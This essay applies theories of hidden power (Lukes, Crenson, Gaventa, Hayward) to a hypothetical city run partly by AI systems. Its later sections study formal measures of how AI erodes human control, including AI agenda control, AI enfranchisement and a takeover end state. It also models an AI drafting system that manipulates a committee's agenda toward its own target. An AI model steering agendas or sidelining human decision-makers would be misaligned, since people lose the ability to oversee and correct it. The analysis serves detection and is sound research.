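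In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) argued that the ordinary analysis of decisions is enough to study nondecisions. If a mayor quietly takes an item off the agenda, that is a decision, and a researcher can trace it like any other. Debnam also complained that Bachrach and Baratz had confused such covert control with a general bias in a community's customs. The mayor presumably removes the item for a purpose, whereas a bias in customs may work against anyone, including the people who make the decisions.

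Debnam is right about the mayor, and researchers who find a deliberate act of exclusion gain little by calling it a nondecision. The distinction is also useful for institutions that use AI. One of the hypothetical councillors may have won her seat by promising better transport at night, and the sorting system works against her as much as against the residents. The definition used in Baltimore would exclude her case because it covered only decisions that protected the decision-maker. But researchers can trace a decision only if someone made one, and it is not obvious that anyone did when US Steel stayed silent or when a message was routinely filed.

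### Lukes's two requirements

Lukes replies that even if researchers cannot show that somebody exercised power, the pluralists cannot conclude that nobody did. He is right, but the same reply could defend a baseless accusation, so it does not support any particular one. Lukes therefore accepts that anyone who alleges hidden power has to meet two requirements.

Lukes requires the researcher to justify the counterfactual. When two parties openly disagree and one prevails, the researcher can easily say what the loser would otherwise have done. Without an open disagreement, the researcher needs other grounds for expecting that people would have thought or acted differently. Lukes also requires the researcher to identify the mechanism, meaning how the powerful party prevented this, whether by acting or by failing to act.

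Together, these requirements partly answer Wolfinger's objection. Silence in Gary could mean that US Steel had power, or that the theory was wrong and people did not care enough about clean air to act. East Chicago provides a separate test of the theory, because people there did act. Evidence of how the company discouraged campaigners then makes power a better explanation of the difference between the two cities. Neither piece of evidence is conclusive, and Lukes says evidence of this kind never will be.

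An omission can be part of a mechanism if the researcher can say what would have happened otherwise. Lukes calls the suppression of an issue through inaction a "double non-event", since one thing that did not happen explains another. In Gary the missing action was fairly specific. Campaigners wanted US Steel to take a clear stand, and open opposition would probably have given them the public dispute they needed. In the hypothetical city, a researcher could work out the consequences of the vendor never checking which messages its system had misclassified, but a claim that the vendor "failed to help the residents" would be too vague.

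The powerful party need not have known about those consequences. Lukes thinks that to attribute power to someone is also to hold them at least partly responsible, so they need only have been able to find out. A drug company exercises power over the public if it sells a dangerous medicine that it could have tested properly. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone thought smoking might be harmful. By this standard, ignorance of the night bus does not excuse the hypothetical vendor if reading a sample of the filed messages would have revealed it.

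If two parties each do enough to secure the same result, removing either one changes nothing. Lukes says that both have exercised power in an "operative" sense, although neither has made a difference to the outcome. Suppose the hypothetical sorting system keeps the night bus off the agenda, but the transport department would have blocked it anyway. A comparison with a city that has the department but not the system would show no effect, so the system would look harmless. Yet anyone who wanted to get the bus onto the agenda would still have to deal with both.

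### How well does the air pollution study do?

Lukes concludes that Crenson meets both requirements, but he also explains why Gary is an unusually easy case. Hardly anyone disputes that people have an interest in not being poisoned. Gary's residents would very plausibly have preferred clean air, given the choice and fuller information, and people in comparable cities did make that choice. Few suppressed issues are likely to have all these advantages. A night bus does not, because it costs money and wakes people up.

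Lukes adds an important condition, that clean air should not have meant unemployment. *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters* (Greer, 1974) examined US Steel's pollution of Gary's water. City hall officials had a "tacit fear" that pressure on the company might cause it to leave. Greer thought the fear had some basis, because the cost of pollution controls often played a part in decisions to phase out older steel mills. Greer also thought that working-class people had good reason to suspect they would end up paying for environmental reforms. Some of Gary's silence may therefore have been a reluctant choice of jobs over clean air.

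East Chicago's workers depended on steel too, and their city still acted. But a city with several steel companies risks less by offending one of them than a city with a single dominant employer does. On this reading, the 13-year gap partly reflects how much each city stood to lose. A defender of Crenson could answer that US Steel's power was precisely its ability to leave, and that the company could have removed the fear by promising to stay. I think the defender has the stronger argument about power, but the company's ability to leave makes it harder to say what the residents would have chosen.

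Pollution might also have kept people quiet by making them ill. *Particulates Matter* (Hunnicutt and Henderson, 2023) studied 414 counties in the western United States, using differences in wind speed to separate the effect of fine-particle pollution from that of other local conditions. For each extra microgram per cubic metre in 2018, members of one political organisation made 21 fewer commitments per county to activities such as demonstrations and phone-banking over the next three years. Hunnicutt and Henderson suggest that pollution damages people's health and weakens the networks that mobilise them. One organisation's members are a narrow measure of political participation, but the result suggests that silence about a serious harm need not be somebody's doing. Pollution's effect on participation does not explain why Gary waited longer than East Chicago, because the two cities were equally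 polluted, and ruling out such explanations is the main advantage of comparing a well-matched pair.

Greer's account of water pollution allows another comparison, between two issues in the same city. US Steel's plant emptied more than 600 million gallons of water a day into the Grand Calumet River and Lake Michigan, but water pollution was not a public issue in Gary until Richard Hatcher campaigned for mayor in 1967. He promised a local ordinance, won, and did nothing to implement it. Fear of the company is only one of the reasons Greer gives. Hatcher at first lacked a majority on the city council, officials knew little about the state of the river, and the lake's currents carried the waste towards Chicago's water supply and away from Gary's. Hatcher's administration made serious efforts to control the same plant's air pollution, with moderate success, so fear of US Steel alone cannot explain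 why the city acted on one issue and not the other.

The results from the 51 cities are also weaker than they first appear. In a note, Lukes reports that Crenson's highest correlation was 0.61 and that most were between 0.20 and 0.40. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, squaring them gives the share of the variation that one factor accounts for, mostly 4% to 16%. With 51 cities, a correlation below about 0.28 would not pass the usual 5% test for distinguishing a real relationship from chance. In the same note, Lukes is much more cautious than in his main text, conceding that Crenson strictly offers only "highly plausible hypotheses", which the evidence supports weakly.

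The correlation between reputation and silence could also arise because the silence produced the reputation. Leaders who noticed that nobody ever challenged local industry might have concluded that industry was powerful. Lukes also cites the political scientist Kenneth Newton, who thought that relying on reputations led Crenson to focus on the motives of industrialists and politicians. Some forms of American city government may have been bad at handling air pollution, whatever anybody wanted. Debnam admired Crenson's ingenuity but complained that he had reduced the 51 cities to "statistical artifacts". That describes the survey fairly, though the histories of Gary and East Chicago supply some of the missing politics.

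Crenson's evidence on the mechanism is stronger, since he had campaigners' own accounts of how US Steel avoided them. Greer's finding of a tacit fear in city hall independently supports his account, although it concerns water and a later period. Companies in the region may still have been less passive than they looked. *The Politics of Pollution in “The Region”*, an article on Indiana's state history blog, quotes Carl Weigand, a local air pollution official, who said in 1969 that a company sometimes only had to telephone a councilman or city hall and mention that it could move its operation. Weigand was discussing a different company's smelting plant, so this does not show that US Steel made such calls. But such a call is a threat, and it would not appear in the minutes, so a researcher who finds no record of action should be slow to conclude that a company's reputation alone explains the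 outcome.

Researchers who study AI in government could improve on Crenson's design. They could match the hypothetical city with a neighbour of similar size, age and bus service where a clerk still reads the letters, and check whether a night bus has come to a vote there. Comparing many cities before and after they adopt a sorting system would also help separate the system's effect from lasting differences between places. A city can also switch off its sorting system for a month, whereas nobody could suspend US Steel's influence. But departments that had learned to expect certain rankings might keep holding back proposals during that month, so a short trial could miss part of the effect.

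### What a claim about a suppressed issue must show

Anyone who claims that an institution has kept an issue from reaching a decision should be able to show:

- that people in the community wanted the issue raised, or had an interest in it that hardly anyone would dispute, on evidence other than the researcher's own opinion;
- that it would probably have come up under a specific and realistic alternative, preferably because it did come up in comparable places;
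- how the institution stopped it, including any omission that mattered and what would have happened without that omission;
- that cost, ignorance, illness, competing issues or a reasonable wish to leave the work to others do not explain the silence equally well;
- what finding would have counted against the claim.

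## How can imposed agreement be told from real agreement?

Researchers who look for suppressed issues usually start from a grievance. If people have none, they may be content. Bachrach and Baratz thought a researcher should presume they are when there is no open or covert conflict, and suggested that perhaps only a philosopher could find out whether such a consensus was genuine. Lukes thought social scientists could make some progress on the question.

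He argues that power is most effective when it shapes what people want and so prevents conflict from arising. Control of information, the mass media and upbringing can all do this without brainwashing. People may then accept their position because they think it natural, believe God ordained it, or can imagine no alternative. The hypothetical city's chatbot, which advised residents against night buses for four years, may have had this kind of power over them.

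People's own reports can be a poor guide even to their health. Lukes takes an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a survey of widows and widowers in India in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. The women were considerably worse off in health and nutrition, but only 2.5% of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of the widowers. Sen attributed the difference to quiet acceptance of deprivation. He could tell that the widows' answers were misleading because illness has signs that can be checked without relying on what people say. There is no similar check on whether people ought to want a night bus. The survey also does not show that anyone had taught the widows to play down their illnesses.

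### Who decides what people really want?

Lukes's answer depends on people's real interests, meaning what they would choose without a system that works against them. On his radical view, such a system may produce the preferences people show when they take part in politics. He contrasts this with the liberal view, which treats those preferences as people's interests.

The danger is that powerful people will claim to know what others would want. The hypothetical mayor could refuse a night bus that residents are demanding by claiming that their real interest is in lower taxes. Lukes's answer is that the people subject to the power must identify their real interests themselves, "exercising choice under conditions of relative autonomy", and in particular independently of that power. He mentions democratic participation as one way to achieve this. Under this rule, neither the mayor nor a researcher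 can decide what the residents' real interests are. Lukes was tempted to argue instead that overriding people's objections always violates their interest in their own autonomy, but this would turn nearly all influence into power.

The autonomy is only relative because nobody forms wants free of all influence. Lukes quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor, who points out that people generally come to like the food they ate as children. It would be silly to say that their culture dominates them, since their taste for that food frustrates no desire or interest of theirs. A researcher therefore has to show both that an influence changed people's minds and that it worked against something they wanted or would have wanted.

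### Indirect evidence

Nobody can directly observe what people would have wanted without the power in question, so Lukes looks for indirect signs. He borrows one from Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist, who noticed that a group may profess one view of the world and act on another. Gramsci thought the group's own view might appear only "occasionally and in flashes", when its members acted together and independently.

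We can therefore learn from how people behave when the apparatus of power breaks down or relaxes. Gramsci's example was the Catholic Church, which suffered heavy losses when the French Revolution cut it off from the faithful. Lukes adds the reactions of Czechs in 1968, when their communist government loosened its controls. Such episodes are hard to interpret because new pressures tend to replace the old ones. A villager who stopped going to Mass during the Revolution may have lost a faith that only constant repetition had sustained, or may have been afraid of the revolutionaries.

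Lukes also looks at how people in ordinary times respond to chances to escape a subordinate position. The sociologist M. N. Srinivas found that a low caste in India could rise within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting the rituals of the Brahmins, the highest caste, although in theory the system forbade this. Lukes uses this finding to challenge observers, who have often thought the caste system reflected a real consensus on values unlike their own. People who climb a hierarchy may still accept it, but Lukes replies that their conduct contradicts the professed belief that caste is hereditary and unchangeable. He is right about that, though they could reject that belief and still think that some castes should rank above others.

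Lukes's better evidence is that many Untouchables, the people at the bottom of the system, converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed equality and offered a way out of caste. Mass conversion is hard to reconcile with contentment with one's place. It is weaker evidence about the people who stayed, who may have believed in the system, seen no real opening or had families to think of. Lukes specifies that people must perceive the opportunities, so an obscure web form that lets the hypothetical residents bypass the chatbot would count for little if hardly anybody used it.

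### A mining valley in Appalachia

*Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (Gaventa, 2018) revisits John Gaventa's 1980 study of a poor coal-mining valley spanning parts of Kentucky and Tennessee. He went there to find out why people facing such glaring inequality seemed so quiet. *Extending Gaventa*, a later reading of the study, identifies the dominant party as the American Association, a multinational company, then British-owned, that held most of the valley's land and coal. Gaventa argued that only the history of the company's relationship with the residents could explain their quiet.

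The original book, *Power and powerlessness*, follows that history from the making of a company valley, through the rise and suppression of union protest between 1929 and 1933, to local voting and the reform movement inside the United Mine Workers. The protests matter for interpreting what came later. If the valley had always been quiet, its people might simply have had different values from the researcher's, but its quiet followed a defeat and so needs another explanation.

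Defeat, exclusion and shaped beliefs can each produce silence, and Gaventa expected them to reinforce one another. Knowt's *Power and Powerlessness*, a set of study notes on the first chapter of his book, describes the sequence. The stronger party wins open disputes because it has more jobs, votes and influence to use. People who keep losing stop raising issues, which frees the winner to put up further barriers, such as threats, favours for potential opponents and procedures that suit it. Over time, the losers may become fatalistic, think less of themselves or adopt the winner's explanation for the way things are. To rebel, they must work back through these stages, recognising a grievance and organising around it before they can win a dispute.

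These forms of power leave different evidence. A researcher can find defeats in the record of past disputes, and exclusion in complaints that people had but were afraid or unable to press. Shaped beliefs are harder to establish, because the researcher must link what people came to think to what the powerful party told them, directly or through schools and newspapers. According to Knowt, Gaventa's method also involves watching what people do when power over them weakens or outside help arrives, and comparing similarly deprived groups who live under different power relations. If the researcher finds no means by which power kept people quiet, and no sign that they would otherwise have acted differently, their silence may reflect a genuine consensus. Without this rule, any contentment could count as proof of manipulation.

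Some of the valley's later history suggests that its people had not simply been content. Gaventa describes two large community organisations, one in Tennessee and one in Kentucky, that began as small groups in places tightly controlled by mining companies. They fought destructive mining and unequal taxation, and later spread across their states. Both grew out of research by activists, who documented how unequally land was owned and used the findings to mobilise residents. If learning who owned the land was enough to start people organising, ignorance had probably contributed to their earlier silence.

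But the activists brought encouragement, contacts and their own opinion of the companies as well as information, so a sceptic could say that they shaped the residents' wants just as the companies had. Gaventa describes himself at the time of the original study as a "young would-be activist", so he was not a neutral observer either. The best reply is that the organisations lasted for decades and took up issues of their own, which would be surprising if their members had only been repeating what visitors told them. Stronger evidence would come from how similar valleys responded to similar visitors where no single company held most of the land.

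The decline of coal removed most of the mining jobs, but it did not provide the test that Lukes wanted. Gaventa and Schwartzman found in *Power and Just Transitions* that new forms of power emerged while old ones remained. Many homes in the valley once had pictures of Franklin Roosevelt and John Kennedy, but in 2016 about 80% of voters in its four counties chose Donald Trump. It would be hasty to call that result manufactured. Gaventa shows that residents were organising against mining companies in the same years that the area was moving to the right, so a vote for president is a crude measure of what people accept about their own valley.

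### Is silence only prudence?

The political scientist James Scott objected that Gaventa might have missed resistance that people hid from researchers and elites. Scott's evidence, which Lukes discusses, comes mostly from slavery, serfdom, untouchability and similar systems. Subordinates in these systems flattered their masters in public but expressed dissent among themselves, in slave quarters, taverns and secret religious meetings. Some of this dissent also reached the public in disguised form, through songs, jokes and rumours.

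Scott distinguishes a "thick" theory, in which subordinates believe in the values that justify their position, from a "thin" one, in which they merely think their position is inevitable. He rejects both for the systems he studied. Slaves and peasants often imagined the social order reversed, and they rebelled fairly often although they almost always lost. If they misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful. This is a strong argument against the thin theory in particular, because people who think their position is inevitable do not usually risk their lives to change it.

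Lukes accepts the evidence but doubts how far it extends. Scott chose societies with open coercion, where people had every reason to pretend and also had places to talk freely. Scott suggests that coercion makes people less likely to comply willingly, because the threat is reason enough to obey. Where nobody makes threats, people have less reason to pretend. Lukes also objects to Scott's rule of treating compliance as tactical when there is no evidence of what people say and do in private. The rule assumes that people are pretending, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. A person can also resent some parts of an arrangement and sincerely believe in others.

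In the hypothetical city, a researcher should look for private dissent but should not expect to find it everywhere. Municipal staff might praise the AI system in meetings because their promotions depend on the managers who bought it, while privately sharing ways to work around it. Interviewers from outside the city government who promised anonymity could probably discover this. Most residents, however, have nothing to fear from saying they would like a night bus. If they don't say so even to their friends, caution is unlikely to be the reason, but the researcher still has to decide whether their agreement is real or whether somebody or something has shaped what they want.

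People may also have given up wanting what they cannot get. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He thought this happened inside a person's own mind, and found it implausible that rulers could deliberately produce such resignation. Lukes disagrees, and adds that power can encourage resignation without anyone intending it. Elster's account is still a useful warning, since the hypothetical residents might have stopped asking for a night bus simply because none ever came. In that case, the system that misfiled their requests contributed to their resignation, but the chatbot's opinion of buses did not.

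### The charge of paternalism

Critics have accused Lukes of reviving the Marxist idea of false consciousness, in which workers who do not pursue their class interests are mistaken about what they want. The political scientist Colin Hay wrote that this treats ordinary people as dupes and places the academic above them in an ivory tower. Nelson Polsby had earlier made the more technical objection that if an analyst can assign interests to a group and dismiss its members' disagreement as false consciousness, no evidence could prove the analyst wrong.

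In his second edition, Lukes defends a more modest version of false consciousness, which he defines as the result of a power to mislead. This power includes censorship and disinformation, as well as subtler ways of making an arrangement look natural when it could be otherwise. Its effects are always partial, and people can see through an ideal and still have good reasons to follow it. He mentions the philosopher Susan Bordo's point that women who diet or have cosmetic surgery often know well what their culture rewards. Recognising that people can be misled is not in itself condescending, since academics are misled too.

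Ted Benton, another critic, raised the harder problem that even if people identify their own interests under relative autonomy, an outsider has to decide which conditions count as autonomous. The outsider must also decide how much of the power over people has to be removed before their answers are valid. A third party might be influencing them in the meantime. And if the conditions are different enough, the person choosing may no longer be the same person in the relevant sense.

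Lukes admits that he wrongly treated each person's interests as a single unit, when they are many and often conflict. For example, a devout Christian may refuse life-saving treatment because she believes accepting it would damn her, and there is no neutral way to say which of her interests is the real one. He now says that what counts as a real interest depends on the purpose and framework of an explanation, which the researcher has to justify. He also cites women's groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose members quickly stopped seeing traditions of deference as good. He finds this evidence compelling only if one can show that no "third source" was pressing them to change their minds.

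These concessions weaken the theory but make it easier to use. A researcher can no longer declare what a group really wants, but can still state in advance which influence is in question and what would count as reducing it, and then accept whatever people choose. The claim that their agreement was imposed then becomes a prediction that they will choose differently once that influence is reduced, which could turn out to be wrong.

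### Can there be power that nobody holds?

Lukes's theory was about people who benefit from other people's compliance. In *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes), a written dialogue, the political scientist Clarissa Hayward argues that power need not involve any such people. Her main example is American housing. Between the 1930s and the early 1960s, a federal agency insured the mortgages on close to a third of new homes, and less than 2% of these mortgages went to African-Americans. The agency insured white buyers' mortgages only if they bought in racially exclusive areas, which gave them a financial interest in keeping those areas exclusive. It stopped discriminating long ago, but homeowners who just want to protect their property and pay low taxes can still reproduce the segregation, and few people would blame a family for moving to a suburb. Hayward thinks researchers should analyse such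 constraints as power if they are social in origin, significant, unequal and possible to change.

Lukes answers that power belongs to agents who could have acted otherwise. He worries that talk of structures gives the powerful an excuse. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, for example, senior officials said the constitution had limited what they could do, and others blamed "the system". Hayward sees the risk, but thinks ignoring structures also gives people an excuse, because everyone who contributes to a harmful pattern can point out that they did nothing wrong. The paper's title comes from a scene in *The Grapes of Wrath* in which a farmer about to lose his home asks whom he can shoot, and a tractor driver replies that maybe there is nobody to shoot.

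Hayward's view fits the hypothetical chatbot rather well. The chatbot's bias against night buses might have come from old budget reports by officials who have since retired. Nobody at the software vendor has an opinion on buses, and nobody wanted to change the residents' minds. Lukes would ask whether anyone could have found out what was in the chatbot's answers and corrected them. He accepts in the dialogue that people who did not cause a problem but could help to remedy it are to that extent responsible, and therefore powerful. The council could read a sample of the answers, so he and Hayward would probably both want it to. A researcher can also measure the effect of the answers before anyone settles whether to call it power.

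### Comparisons that could settle it

If the hypothetical residents say they are happy without a night bus, several explanations would fit that answer equally well. These explanations lead to different predictions about what residents will say or do in other circumstances.

| Why hypothetical residents do not ask for a night bus | What they say in private | If the city runs a trial bus | After hearing both sides from people they trust |
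|---|---|---|---|
| They think it is not worth the money | The same as in public | Little demand to keep it | Most keep their view |
| They are afraid to ask | They want one | They use it, and ask to keep it if that seems safe | Little change |
| They have given up hope | "It will never happen" | Interest returns | Little change until a bus looks possible |
| The chatbot has shaped their view | Reasons that resemble the chatbot's | Hard to predict | Many change their minds |

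The last column is not enough evidence on its own, because a good discussion might change people's minds whatever they had heard before. It should be compared with results from a similar city whose chatbot has never discussed buses. Suppose 20% of residents in the hypothetical city want a night bus, compared with 45% in the second city. Random samples from both cities spend a weekend questioning bus operators, night-shift workers and taxpayers' groups. If support afterwards is 42% in the first city and 46% in the second, the gap has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 4. That would suggest that the original difference came from what residents had heard, and records of their conversations could show whether they had heard it from the chatbot. If support is instead 22% and 46%, the gap has barely changed. The two cities may have different needs, or a weekend may be too short to undo four years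 of influence. A survey from before the chatbot arrived would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Even a clear effect would not prove that the agreement was imposed. The chatbot may have told residents, accurately, that the bus would cost a great deal and carry six people a night. Lukes cannot decide whether rational persuasion is a form of power, because the persuader causes a change of mind but the other person freely accepts the reasons. A researcher would need to check whether the chatbot's claims were true and whether it left out anything important, such as the hospital staff who finish work at two in the morning. The researcher should also tell residents how their opinions had probably formed and ask whether they still held them. Some may be annoyed but still not want the bus, and a researcher who thinks they should want it would then have to persuade them, as anyone else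 would.

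## Can collective control be given a formal measure?

Comparisons between cities can help explain why residents do not ask for a night bus, but each one takes a lot of work and covers only one issue. A city that wanted to know whether its council had less control this year than last would need a measure it could calculate repeatedly. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose three such measures in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. The report, written for the research organisation RAND, draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision.

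### Counting the groups that can settle a decision

The model describes a decision-making body by its decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle an outcome by agreeing, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three or more members form a decisive coalition, and the minimal ones have exactly three. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

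They also describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people have decision-making roles. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes the make-up of the decisive groups. In AI agenda control, AI excludes some options from consideration. Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls this the most subtle of the three because people do not know about the excluded options.

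A small example, reconstructed from textbook social choice theory rather than taken from Moon and Boudreaux, shows what the measures detect. Suppose the hypothetical council has a transport committee of five people who decide by majority. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so the committee has ten, all entirely human. The city then replaces some members with AI systems.

| AI systems on the hypothetical committee | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
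|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI systems on the committee, only one of the ten minimal coalitions is still all-human. The three remaining people can still pass whatever they agree on, but if they split two to one, the AI systems can decide the result. The third replacement matters more in practice because it allows the AI systems to outvote all the people together, yet it removes only one all-human coalition, while the first removed six. A city that tracked only this count would therefore worry least about the replacement that ended its human majority.

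The example combines two of Moon and Boudreaux's pathways, which affect minimal coalitions differently when they occur separately. If the city abolishes two of the five seats, the minimal coalitions shrink from three members to two and their number falls from ten to three, but they remain all-human. If it instead keeps all five people and adds two AI systems, a majority needs four members, and five of the 35 minimal coalitions are all-human. Because the size of minimal coalitions can move in either direction, it means little unless the researcher also knows who is in them.

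The same caution applies to the end state that Moon and Boudreaux identify, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. They suggest monitoring how far an institution is from this point, beyond which people might be unable to recover control. But a jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, made up of all its members. By the textbook definition, it has reached the end state, and so has a country with a human dictator. Boudreaux says in the interview that "the AIs are in control" in the end state he has in mind, so the warning depends on who belongs to the coalition as well as on there being only one.

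### The power to make the only proposal

Agenda control is harder to count. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models how much it can achieve even when everyone votes freely. In the local referendums it studies, officials such as a school superintendent propose a single public spending budget, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, the budget reverts to a level that the law usually fixes in advance, such as the previous year's spending or zero.

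Suppose the five human members of the hypothetical transport committee want to spend 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 million dollars on road repairs. The city now spends 20 million. Each member judges a budget by its distance from their preferred amount, so ten million too much is as bad as ten million too little. If anyone can propose an amendment, the committee should settle on 50, the median member's choice, because a majority prefers 50 to any other figure.

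Now suppose that only the city's AI system can draft proposals, and that its vendor has tuned it to fill as many potholes as possible, which would take 90 million. The committee would reject 90 million but pass 80 million by three votes to two. The median member wants 50 million, so she is indifferent between 80 million and leaving spending at 20 million, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. (If indifferent voters said no, the system would have to propose slightly less.) Four of the five members would have preferred 50 million, but none of them could propose it.

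If *m* is the amount the median member wants and *q* is the status quo, the highest proposal that will pass when *q* is below *m* is:

2*m* − *q*

With *m* at 50 and *q* at 20, this gives 80. If the city were already spending 40, the system could get only 60, and at 50 it could get no increase. If the city were spending nothing, the committee would accept anything up to 100, so the system could get its full 90. Romer and Rosenthal emphasise that the worse the status quo, the more the proposer can extract. In their general model the decisive voter is not always the median one, but the threat works the same way.

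Oregon's schools later provided a test. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its proposed levy often fell back to very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by using the fallback as a threat. The same arithmetic applies when software sets the agenda, so a tolerable default can weaken the hypothetical council's system even if nobody changes the software. A larger menu may not help. If the system offered budgets of 80, 85 and 90, the committee would have more choice but still spend 80.

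Agenda control also has benefits. Romer and Rosenthal point out that open majority rule sometimes has no stable winner, whereas a single proposal always produces a decision and saves time. The hypothetical councillors like their shorter meetings and might accept a result of 55 in exchange for them, but they cannot judge that trade-off if they do not know that 50 was possible.

A series of votes can give the setter even more power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who has no vote but can make a new proposal after each round. Suppose three councillors are dividing 90 million dollars among their districts, starting with 30 million each, and the system that drafts the proposals favours a new data centre. The system first proposes 31 million for the first district, 31 for the second and nothing for the third, which leaves 28 for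 the data centre. The first two councillors gain, so they vote yes. It then proposes 32, 0 and 1, which the first and third councillors prefer, and finally 0, 1 and 2, which the second and third prefer. After three free majority votes, the data centre has 87 million.

Ali and colleagues find that the setter can have "dictatorial power" even over councillors who foresee this and vote accordingly. The result requires enough rounds and, for every policy except the setter's favourite, another policy that both the setter and a majority prefer. Disputes over how to divide money usually meet the second condition, because someone can always win over a new majority with money taken from the old minority. The road budget does not, because no majority wants to move away from 50 once the committee has reached it. The result also assumes that everyone's preferences are common knowledge, which is only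 approximately true in real councils.

### Would the coalition counts notice?

In the road-repair example, the committee still has five human members and ten all-human minimal coalitions of three. If a researcher counts only the people who vote, none of Moon and Boudreaux's three measures changes while spending rises from 50 to 80.

The researcher could instead ask who can bring about a change from 20 to 50. No group of people can do so alone, because the AI system has to propose it. Each minimal coalition therefore consists of the system and any three people. There are still ten such coalitions, but each now has four members. On this reading, agenda control has a very large effect on the measures. Moon and Boudreaux include agenda control among their pathways, which suggests that they want it to count.

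The result therefore depends on whether the researcher lists the drafting system as a participant, and the committee's rules don't determine that. If any member can add a proposal at the meeting, the system is not needed and the count should return to three humans. If members could do so in theory but have forgotten how, it is unclear which count is right. In either case the researcher must investigate who controls the agenda before calculating anything, so a coalition count can record agenda control but is a poor way to discover it.

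### Voting-power indices

Social scientists have long measured voting power by counting coalitions. The Shapley–Shubik index, from 1954, considers every possible order in which members could join a coalition one at a time. A member's score is the share of orders in which their arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The Banzhaf measure, from 1965, ignores order and gives the probability that a member's vote would change the result if all the other members voted at random. On a committee of five under majority rule, that happens when the other four split evenly, which has a probability of 6/16, or 37.5%.

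These indices add to Moon and Boudreaux's counts an estimate of how often each member would matter. A dispute over applying them to the European Union anticipated the problem of AI drafting. In the EU, the Commission proposes laws and the member states' governments vote on them in the Council. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, objected that the indices cannot account for who has the power to set the agenda under a given procedure. They also objected that the indices either ignore what the participants want or include it in ways that give unstable and misleading results.

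Both complaints apply to the road-repair example. The drafting system has no vote, so its Shapley–Shubik score is zero. If the researcher adds it as a participant whose agreement is necessary, its score rises to one half, and each of the five people gets a tenth. But the score would still be one half if the system favoured the same 50 million that the median member wants, or if the city already spent 50 million and the system could change nothing.

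In a follow-up, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis report that the indices' defenders agreed that the method leaves out the EU's institutional structure, but still thought it useful for designing institutions under uncertainty. The defenders have a point. A city writing a charter does not know what councillors will want in twenty years, so a measure that ignores today's preferences may be fairer for that purpose. Under some assumptions about the setter's behaviour, the indices also give a reasonable picture of the voters' relative power. That would help the hypothetical city compare its councillors, but it would not measure how much power they had collectively lost to the drafting system.

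### Having options and understanding them

Another approach measures what someone could achieve from a given position, without considering votes. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues define a measure called POWER, which is how well an ideal planner starting from that position could do, on average, across many possible goals. A position has high POWER if someone in it could successfully pursue many different goals.

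A simplified version is easy to calculate. Suppose the hypothetical council can send a new bus route to any of four districts, and a researcher treats each district as equally likely to be the one the council will want. A goal scores 1 if the council can achieve it and 0 if not. The average is 1 with an open agenda, but it falls to 0.5 if the AI system only ever drafts routes for two of the districts. The researcher can therefore detect agenda control without knowing what the council currently wants, even when every vote is cast freely by humans.

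POWER can overstate how much control real people have, because it assumes an ideal planner who knows what every action will do. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that you are not particularly empowered if an AI gives you a remote control to the universe but does not tell you what the buttons do. In the bus example, suppose the council has four unlabelled buttons, one for each district. Its POWER is still 1, because an ideal planner would press the right one, but councillors who have to guess will succeed a quarter of the time. A vendor could therefore raise the hypothetical council's score by giving it a settings page with forty adjustable weights, even if no councillor knew what any of them did.

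The post also suggests considering how well people can predict a system's behaviour. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who writes prompts and picks the best result. A reply to the post compares composing at a piano with programming sound waves directly. Programming can produce any sound, but most people would find it much easier to write a tune at the piano. A researcher could test the hypothetical councillors by asking them to predict how changing the settings would alter next week's ranking. Accurate predictions would not be enough to show control, since prisoners can usually predict when the doors will lock but cannot change the time.

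POWER is also awkward to apply to a group. The calculation gives the planner one goal at a time, but nine councillors have different goals and may block one another. Treating them as a single planner ignores these disagreements. Scoring each councillor separately avoids this problem, but Yang and colleagues' simulations showed that an assistant can make one person more capable at a bystander's expense. Even if all nine councillors scored high, the council might not be able to get anything done.

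### Testing the drafting system as a voting rule

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies social choice theory to the AI system itself. It treats the system as a rule that takes a task and the stated preferences of the people affected, and returns an outcome. Researchers can then judge the system by standards developed for elections. One standard, participation, requires that nobody get a worse result by stating a preference than by staying silent. Another requires that the system not choose an outcome if everyone prefers a different available one.

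Nobody can prove that a large AI system always meets such standards, so Bachmann and colleagues propose running it on many inputs and counting how often it fails. They also suggest comparing its output with what it produces without using people's preferences. If people prefer the second output, something has gone wrong.

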